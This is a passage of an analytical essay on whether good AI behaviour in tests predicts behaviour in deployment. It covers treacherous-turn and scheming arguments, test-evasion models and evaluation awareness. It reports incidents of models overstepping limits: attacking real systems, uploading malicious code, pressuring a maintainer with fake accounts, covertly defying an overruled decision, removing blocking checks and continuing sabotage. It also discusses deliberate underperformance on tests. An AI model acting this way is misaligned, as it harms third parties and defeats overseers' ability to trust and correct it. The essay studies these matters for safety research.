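Ofria then gave the organisms the same random mix of inputs in the test as they met elsewhere, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and they evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test. If its choices were independent, it would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten tests. But repeating the test any number of times would not have exposed the earlier organisms, which recognised it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking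 in real time how fast each line of descent copied itself and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's test deleted the mutants that revealed their speed and kept those that did not, so he accidentally selected for concealment. No organism wanted anything or knew that he existed. Muehlhauser counts this as a treacherous turn because he defines the term by the change in behaviour when the monitoring stops. The case lacks the part of Bostrom's argument that makes the danger severe, because the organisms weren't waiting until they were strong enough to resist, and Ofria could delete a fast one whenever he found it.

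### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

An explanation that fits any amount of good behaviour may seem to justify too much doubt. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares the treacherous turn to a defence of belief in God. Some philosophers argue that suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as a deer dying alone in a forest fire, probably serves none, so a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. *Sceptical theists* reply that people know too little about God's possible reasons to conclude this. Bostrom similarly denies that people can infer that an AI is benevolent from its seemingly benevolent behaviour in tests.

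Critics object that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. A believer who finds an injured child in the woods could not be confident that helping is right, because the suffering might serve some hidden good. Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has a similar consequence. Bostrom allows that an AI might hide its intelligence as well as its goals by deliberately failing some harder tests. If so, Danaher writes, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time.

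He draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that Bostrom's idea is absurd and amounts to David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, applied only to AI. People rightly ignore Hume's point in daily life, so they should also go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right and hasn't gone far enough, in which case people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already crossed the line.

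The comparison with Hume is incomplete, because Hume's doubt applies to every regularity and gives no reason to expect an exception tomorrow. Bostrom's argument gives a reason why the agent's behaviour would change, and the threshold model shows roughly when, since defection becomes the better choice at $p = 0.2$. Bostrom's argument also applies only to agents that meet its premises. Watson's engineers knew how they had built it and had no reason to think it could plot, so nobody needs its good record to conclude that it wasn't plotting. Danaher's worry is more serious for an agent whose abilities its overseers don't understand, since an agent that hid its abilities would also have a clean record.

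Both of Danaher's conclusions also depend on treating a hidden goal as either irrelevant or overwhelming. He notes that a tiny probability of catastrophe shouldn't count for much, while a probability of 0.05 or 0.1 might. Whether to stop research, run more tests or carry on depends on which is closer to the truth, and we can't determine that from good behaviour below the threshold.

### Would a weaker system give itself away?

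AI systems will presumably be weak before they are strong, and a weak one might be bad at hiding its goals. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2016 that he expected a system with limited resources to find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. Others have called his scenario the "sordid stumble". A clumsy agent might think it had a 30% chance of success when it really had 1%, and defect while people could still easily stop it.

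This depends on systems going through a long enough period of wanting to hide their goals but doing it badly. Bostrom thinks that period could be short. By Danaher's account, Bostrom suggests that when an AI first realises it needs to deceive people, it might quickly hide that realisation. According to LessWrong, general ability is useful for many tasks, while having exactly a human's goals is useful for few. If so, skill at concealment could develop early as a by-product of general ability.

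Developers would also have to respond correctly when an agent reveals a hidden goal by mistake. If they discard the agents that slip and keep the rest, as Ofria did, they select for careful agents. A slip shows that their training method produces hidden goals, so they should also have less trust in the agents that never slipped.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who once found Bostrom's argument persuasive, argues that events have already gone differently from Bostrom's story. He had expected, based on that story, that the good behaviour of general AI would be a pretence. Language models are general AI systems, he says, and they plainly do what people want because of how they work, not as part of a plan to gain strength and strike later.

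Good behaviour can't establish this by itself, since a model with a hidden goal would behave well too. Barnett's claim is plausible for models too limited to carry out such a plan. Their record is then good evidence about what they are like, and some evidence about what similar training would produce in a more capable system. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about systems that can plan and understand their situation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that current systems already show the separate abilities that a treacherous turn would combine. Experiments can now examine how these systems behave in tests and elsewhere.

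*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a related complaint about similar arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes no predictions that people can test before superintelligent systems exist. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats every clean record as a sign of better concealment. But the threshold model does make predictions about earlier systems. If hidden goals are common, some agents should defect when they wrongly believe they can succeed, and agents that plan poorly should reveal their goals by mistake. Finding none of this across a wide range of systems would be evidence against the view that training often produces hidden goals, though weaker evidence if the systems are skilled enough to recognise the tests.

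### Counting goals

If the record doesn't change the odds, the dispute is about what the prior odds should be. The treacherous-turn hypothesis consists of an ordinary goal and an ability to plan. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can work out what its overseers will do, will arrive by itself at the rule "cooperate while $p$ is below 0.2 and defect above it". The rule looks as contrived as Goodman's "grue", but nobody has to write it into the agent's goal.

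The same planning works for almost any lasting goal, which is the basis of the *counting argument* that Carlsmith sets out. If training rewards an agent for collecting gold coins, an honest agent has to want gold coins or something closely tied to them, while a schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training serves any of these. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training will probably produce a schemer.

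Carlsmith doesn't accept this strict version. He notes that most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. Even if there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every non-scheming one, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities could cancel the difference, and a large training run has far more than 100 steps. He gives more weight to a vaguer version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless there is good reason to think that training avoids it. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its situation, and trained by standard methods on varied long tasks.

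Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and almost every function that gets the 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong. Counting functions would suggest that the network must fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalise. Training could also end up with a network that fits the training data and fails on everything else, but it doesn't. Researchers have constructed such networks and found them close to the good solutions that ordinary training reaches.

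They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should treat all possibilities as equally likely if they have no reason to favour any. The answer this rule gives depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means picking two points on the circumference, 1/2 if it means picking a point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if it means picking the chord's midpoint anywhere in the circle. Similarly, to say how likely scheming is, someone has to say how training picks an agent.

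One reply to Belrose and Pope is that they should have counted settings of a network's weights rather than functions. As with the 1,000 switches, simpler results come from more settings, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. The reply defends counting arguments in general, but nobody has carried out such a count for schemers. It would have to include the settings needed for planning as well as those for the goal.

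The comparison with addition also has a limit. A network that has only memorised its examples fails on new problems, so developers find out. A schemer would pass, because it understands what its developers want and has a reason to provide it. Successful generalisation therefore shows that training doesn't select at random among everything that fits, but it isn't direct evidence against a hidden goal. Carlsmith compares the question to guessing where Bob had dinner in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The ratio matters less if Bob has a favourite cuisine, but it would still be strange to ignore it.

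### A simple goal and the cost of planning

Some people argue that training is more likely to produce a schemer because a schemer can have any lasting goal, including a very simple one, while an honest agent needs the particular goal that training rewards. Carlsmith thinks this advantage is real but probably tiny. Both kinds of agent have to understand concepts such as honesty and reward to do well, so a simpler goal only saves parameters used to specify which concept is the goal. If the agent has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

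Whether 50 is a small number depends on how training works. If training resembles a random draw from all the settings that fit, 50 bits change the odds by a factor of about $10^{15}$. If training instead favours whatever earns more reward, freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly improve the agent's score. Carlsmith mostly has the second case in mind. He also points out that a strong preference for simplicity would predict schemers with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximising hydrogen if that were the simplest goal available, and he doubts that training would produce them.

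A schemer may benefit from having a simpler goal, but it must do extra work to connect that distant goal to the task in front of it and to keep checking for opportunities to defect. Carlsmith guesses that this extra work outweighs the benefit, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on subtle evidence that it could now succeed. This may be less of a barrier than it sounds, because competent agents already have to respond sharply to small differences. For example, an agent in a maze may need to turn around because a single wall is missing.

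The extra work matters less for a system that already plans and models people to do its job. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that anyone asking about a powerful AI has already assumed these abilities, so the need for them shouldn't be counted again as a reason to doubt scheming. That is right about having the abilities, but a scheming system would still have to use them on its hidden goal during every task, which takes time that an honest system could spend on the task.

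Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems will have the kind of goals the argument needs. They think a network learns many habits for different circumstances, which people summarise as a goal. This describes the maze agent well, since it went to the cheese when it was near and to the corner otherwise. It is a worse description of an agent that represents a distant outcome and works out how to reach it, as a person does when booking a flight. The treacherous turn requires an agent more like this, because an agent with only a collection of habits would have no reason to hold back until the right moment.

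A capable system that lacks the intended goal need not be a schemer. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes that it might simply want reward, a goal that requires no long-term plan. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds a third possibility, a "kludge" of motives that each happened to earn reward in training. All three could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. The reward-seeker should be easier to catch than the schemer, because an agent that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to pass up a good opportunity for a better one later. The kludge may never look for such opportunities.

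Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith puts it at 25%. The estimates differ partly because Carlsmith assumes a capable system that already has goals and understands its situation.

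## How far does good conduct in tests predict what current AI systems do elsewhere?

Many current AI systems can tell, or at least suspect, when someone is testing them. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it gives every test a feature that ordinary use lacks. Suppose the designers of the corridor agent paint the walls blue for every test. They put the coin at cell 0, and each time the agent turns left and picks it up. This rules out the goal "reach the right end" but not "reach the coin in a blue corridor, otherwise the right end", because nobody has watched the agent with the coin at 0 and plain walls.

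An agent planning a treacherous turn would have a reason to behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but a system can do so without any such plan. It may have the intended goal but misunderstand its situation, for example by mistaking a real company for part of an exercise. Or it may be brittle, so that its good behaviour depended on an incidental feature of the tests and lapses without it. These explanations lead to different predictions. A system with a mistaken belief should change course when it learns the truth, while one with a different goal may carry on. A brittle system may change its behaviour when someone alters a detail that doesn't affect what is at stake.

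### What a passed test leaves open

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing as a problem of identifiability. Under a test regime $E$, the evaluator sees a finite set of interactions. Each hypothesis $\theta$ about the system implies a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ given the interaction so far, $h$, and a signal $z$. The signal is anything the system can observe that correlates with being in a test, such as the format of a prompt, whether or not the system recognises it as a sign of a test.

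Let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability of the test results $D$ if hypothesis $\theta$ is true. If the true hypothesis is $\theta^*$, its *indistinguishability set* is

$$\mathcal{I}(E,\theta^*) \;=\; \{\theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D) \text{ for all } D\}.$$

These hypotheses assign the same probability as each other to any given set of test results. Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in a finite range of interactions, that behaviour depends on $z$ under some of the hypotheses being considered, and that two of the hypotheses make the same predictions within that range but different ones outside it. No test within that range can then tell those two apart, because every possible set of results has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with the two goals in the corridor.

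The result depends mostly on the third assumption, since tests can't separate two hypotheses that agree on everything in them. For this reason, Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. It doesn't apply if something else, such as the inductive bias of training, fixes how the system behaves outside the tests, and it doesn't give the probability that a particular system has a hidden second policy. It is useful because it shows where earlier results stop applying. Methods for inferring rewards from behaviour usually assume that the agent acts the same way whoever is watching, and an agent that responds to $z$ violates that assumption.

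Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to get past lava in a 10×10 grid. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge, but in deployment they are there only half the time. One agent avoids the lava either way. Another also tries to save steps, and takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated test episodes, the careful agent failed in 0.009% and the step-saver in 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

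A third agent in the example is not trying to save steps. It relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing. A test without guardrails would distinguish the careful agent from the other two, but both of those would end up in the lava, so an observer would have to look at their routes to tell whether an agent was heading competently for a shortcut or had lost its way. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that behaviour can depend on test signals in this way in practice.

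Testing keeps much of its value despite the theorem. A test that finds a failure shows that the failure is possible. Tests can also show whether behaviour persists under particular changes, and can put an upper bound on how often a known kind of failure occurs within the range they cover. Tests alone can't show that this bound holds outside that range.

How far behaviour can diverge also depends on how much the system can observe about whether it is in a test. Let $R$ be the regime, test or use, each equally likely, and let $Z$ now stand for everything the system observes. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about $R$. Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

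$$V \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action, and the information is in natural-logarithm units. If the system's observations let it guess the regime correctly 60% of the time, the information is about 0.02 and the bound is about 0.2. A system that never misbehaved in tests could then misbehave in at most about 20% of real cases. Bringing the limit down to 1% would require tests so realistic that the system guessed right only about 50.5% of the time. Even 1% might be too much if the system fails in the cases where most is at stake.

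### Testing a system that takes the test into account

The bound holds whatever the system is trying to do. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) ask how a system would behave if it chose its conduct with the test in mind. They don't assume that it has real desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars had no desires, but they contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A regulator who ignored the possibility of such software would have misread the results.

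In the main example, a company runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant. If it never catches the assistant writing deliberately insecure code, it uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to insert flaws once it is in use.

Suppose a misaligned assistant would insert a flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a clean record would lower the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. If the assistant could always tell tests from use and inserted flaws only in use, it would be certain to pass and the odds would stay even.

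The result is more interesting if the assistant can't tell them apart at all. It then has to use a single probability $p$ of inserting a flaw everywhere. If a flaw in real use is worth 1 to it and secure code is worth nothing, it does best by maximising

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p,$$

its chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it could then expect to insert. The best choice is $p = 1/1001$. The company catches such an assistant about 63% of the time. If it misses one, the assistant inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. A clean record raises the odds of alignment only from even to about 2.7 to 1, much less than in the naive calculation, but the tests have also forced the misaligned assistant to behave well nearly all the time.

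The formula also implies that if the assistant values writing secure code in real use even a thousandth as much as inserting a flaw, it does best never to insert one, because it would give up too much by losing the chance to be used. The company could learn nothing about the assistant's goal from the tests, but it would get secure code as long as the assistant couldn't tell tests from use.

Real tests probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 1% of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. In the model, a misaligned assistant then does best to write secure code whenever it is unsure and insert flaws only in the hundred or so uses that are unmistakably real, so a million more tests would not catch it. If instead some tests are obviously tests but no real use is recognizable as real, an assistant that sees no clear sign has reason to think the case is real. It may then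 misbehave in a realistic test, so running more of those tests helps. Kovařík and colleagues point out that whether more tests help depends on assumptions about the system and its situation, including how often it can tell tests from real use.

All of this assumes that the company recognises insecure code when it sees it. Kovařík and colleagues call their models basic illustrations and warn against concluding from them that enough tests could make the harm arbitrarily small. They argue against waiting for more evidence of strategic behaviour before preparing for it, because evaluators might not notice when it begins. They also consider the view that tests of superintelligent systems are bound to fail and will only create false confidence, and find the evidence for it far from conclusive.

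### How often current systems suspect a test

By late 2026, AI systems commonly suspected that they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

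If suspicion made the model behave better, only the 4% of cases in which it voiced none could show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A thousand cases without a failure would then count as 40, and the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 7.5% instead of 0.3%. Even this assumes the model had no unspoken suspicion in those 40 cases. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, all thousand would count.

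The 96% figure doesn't establish whether the model has a different goal, has a mistaken belief or is brittle, and a model with exactly the intended goal might well notice that a contrived situation looks contrived. Nor does it establish how well the model tells tests from real use, because that also depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it did so in 96% of real cases too, it could not use the suspicion to behave differently in tests, but if it did so in only 5%, the suspicion would be an excellent guide.

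cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a similar distinction between awareness and *evaluation invariance*, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Anthropic had examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and in 43% of transcripts it found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of which way these choices changed, or by how much. An aware model might be more careful, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is real.

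*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives one small comparison between runs in which a model mentioned that it might be in a test and runs in which it didn't. In a simulated AI company, the project lead had overruled a model's objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. It mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 12 runs. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

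Suspicion therefore made little visible difference, although a sample of 20 could easily miss a moderate effect. Gemini also voiced suspicion more often than the other models, and Lynch and colleagues can't rule out that recognising the scenario as a test caused both the suspicion and the secrecy. In their main transcript, the model's written reasoning shows that it understood the decision was final and chose to act covertly, which is evidence against an ordinary mistake. It is still unclear whether the model would do the same in a real company. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on this same model, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

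### Real systems taken for simulations

A model can also treat something real as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environments and the connection was open. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents it knew of to a mistaken belief that the internet was simulated, because the models' written reasoning kept describing it that way. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

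Anthropic tested the explanation by editing the evidence in the transcripts and re-running the models from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is consistent with the model having mistakenly believed that the attack was allowed and failed to check.

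The same method gave a different result for Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

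These experiments are evidence against explaining Mythos 5's behaviour by a simple mistaken belief. They are also evidence against some kinds of hidden goal, since Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, and a model indifferent to harm would have had no reason to stop. The model certainly didn't fail for lack of skill, since each run involved at least ten hours of active work. One remaining hypothesis is that its goal is to finish the task unless harm is certain. Another is that it has learned to avoid harm only in situations that are clearly real, and that this restraint is unreliable when the signs are mixed. The model may behave the same way in most situations under either hypothesis, and the re-runs don't show which is correct.

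One good outcome can mislead. Another model in Anthropic's assessment, an internal research model, attacked real systems after concluding that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the transcript, it went on attacking in most runs. An observer who saw only the original run might have credited the model with good values and a false belief.

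Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of failures this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted range. This gap in coverage is like the missing levels in CoinRun, and it would have existed even if no model had ever suspected it was being tested. Once designers know of such a gap, they can add the missing situation to their tests.

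UK AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during exercises where it had deliberately left internet access on. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one among the 79 runs of other models. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

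In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with invalid arguments that the people involved were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief can't easily explain that, though the model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what guided it while it worked. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

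### Why newer models did better

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Before taking such action, the newer models always said that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. These runs therefore don't show whether the newer models would behave well in a real environment or convince themselves that it was simulated too.

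XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a test it had kept separate, but this evidence also comes from a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes more generally that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught a model to do well on the benchmarks.

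An experiment could help separate the two explanations by varying the signs of testing while keeping the task the same. As those signs disappear, the newer models' advantage should shrink if awareness of being tested caused the improvement, and remain if training did. Even if it remained, this would not identify the models' goal, since training might have taught them a rule that covers this kind of exercise and little else.

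### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely, but this does not settle how far good conduct in tests predicts conduct elsewhere. Part of the report's case is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessments of the current ones. The report lists among its limitations that its models' awareness of being tested may be more widespread than Anthropic believes.

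METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted it but did not.

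An argument from limited ability applies equally to a model with a hidden goal, a model with false beliefs and a brittle model, because none of them could cause a catastrophe without the necessary skills. METR's agreement is therefore evidence about the size of the risk in mid-2026, but it doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

In the threshold model of the treacherous turn, an agent with a hidden goal has no reason to reveal it while it is too weak to succeed. Anyone applying METR's conclusion to a more capable model would therefore need other evidence for it.

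The estimate of ability also comes partly from tests. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a system that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, so a test establishes a minimum for the system's ability but can't by itself establish a maximum.

### The evidence that test conduct carries over

People can check whether test results predict behaviour in use, at least for common situations. The best evidence that they do comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which compared how often models respected warnings in test cases and in similar cases from *production*, the real work that people give the models. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production. We would have no reason to expect this if the scores had depended entirely on the models' awareness of being tested.

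The direction of the remaining gap is also surprising. Models that often engage in *metagaming*, reasoning about how someone will assess them, respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that models' beliefs about the purpose of the test partly explain this. For example, a model that would respect a real warning might try to get past one it took for a puzzle. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, so it would be a mistake to correct every test score downwards.

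This result concerns how models rank on one familiar kind of behaviour. It is good evidence that tests have some value even when systems are aware of being tested. It is weaker evidence about situations that rarely or never arise in production, since the comparison could not have included them.

Large records also provide evidence of how common serious failures are. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If failures like these had been common across those situations, Anthropic would almost certainly have found more.

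The number of transcripts can still be too reassuring, because few of the 481 million can have contained the combination that mattered, an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. The failure rate across all transcripts is weak evidence of how often models fail in that situation. Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident, and a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5.

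Production records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. This apparent misreading suggests the agent was mistaken about what its user wanted, and gives little reason to suspect that it had a different goal. Because the failure happened in real work, evaluators don't have to ask whether the model was only responding to a test.

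OpenAI also lists limits to these records. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and its own researchers' work may not resemble other people's. OpenAI therefore uses other AI agents to search for failures, letting them alter tasks and environments and try again after seeing how a model responds. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked them. A determined search that finds nothing is better evidence than the same number of routine cases, because it covers many more situations in which good and bad goals would lead to different actions.

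UK AISI tested models in another unusual situation by placing them partway through an attempt at sabotage and checking whether they continued it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Models rarely meet this situation in ordinary work, so records of that work might have shown no difference between them. UK AISI advises caution about the results because models may suspect they are being tested and the tests had limited coverage, but if a model suspects a test and still continues the sabotage, that is a failure evaluators can investigate.

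OpenAI also has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed. This keeps the variety of real work and removes many of the signs of an invented test, though a model that uses tools may detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool replies. The method can reproduce only situations that people have already brought to a model. These would not include a system's first real opportunity to act against its overseers and succeed, and a failure then would do too much harm to serve as a test.

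## Can training history or internal structure tell the goals apart?

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee that an agent has the right goal, and Santos-Grueiro proved that tests can't distinguish two hypotheses that agree on everything within the tests' range. Both results assume that the observer sees only behaviour. Two corridor agents could have identical records of a thousand walks to a coin at cell 10, even though one trained with the coin in random places and the other only ever saw it at cell 10. Their networks could also differ, with only one containing something that responds to the coin's position.

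An observer can treat such a fact as evidence under Bayes' rule. Suppose that 80% of networks whose goal is the coin contain a coin detector, and 20% of networks whose goal is the right end do. Finding a detector then multiplies the odds in favor of the coin by 4, from 9:1 to 36:1. Episodes with the coin at 10 could not change these odds, however many the observer saw. To estimate the two percentages, somebody must usually have examined other agents and learned their goals by testing them in situations that separate the goals.

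### Choices that training never required

Jason Brown and Edward Young measured the effect of training history in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their agents learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in random 8×8 mazes that it saw as images. It gained 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, one copy for each of the four red and four black objects, which gave 96 more agents, or 108 in all.

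Each of these training mazes contained only one object, so an agent that learned to reach red crosses never had to choose between objects. Its goal might have been to reach red crosses, red things, crosses or any object. For the test, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze. They ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

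The agents could have chosen erratically, since nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score $V$ for each agent, much as chess ratings score players. The probability that the agent picks object A over object B then depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

Under this rule, if an agent picks a red cross over a red ring by 2 to 1, and a red ring over a black ring by 2 to 1, it must pick the red cross over the black ring by 4 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted which object it would pick more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right 89.73% of the time. That figure averages the results for a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

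So a goal hypothesis that ranks the objects predicts these agents well in mazes unlike any in their training. But the scores came from watching the agents choose, so the result shows that they had stable preferences, not that anyone could have known those preferences beforehand.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, the agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too.

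Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses became more attracted to red in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Both agents had learned to go to red crosses, so their behaviour in mazes containing only a red cross would hardly distinguish them.

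### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value to the agent is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

Here $\phi$ lists the object's features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The ten numbers are in $w$. The matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects another. In a maze with a single object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

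$$p = \frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}},$$

where the 1 stands for wandering around until time runs out.

The simulation starts with the same small value for all ten numbers. For each training stage, it takes 100 steps in the direction that most increases

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p).$$

The function $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is highest when $p$ is one half, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The next stage starts where the last one ended. After the final stage, the method compares the values of two objects to predict how often the agent will pick each. The matrix, $\tau$ and the starting value contain 57 numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted these to the choices of some agents and used the same numbers to predict the choices of the others.

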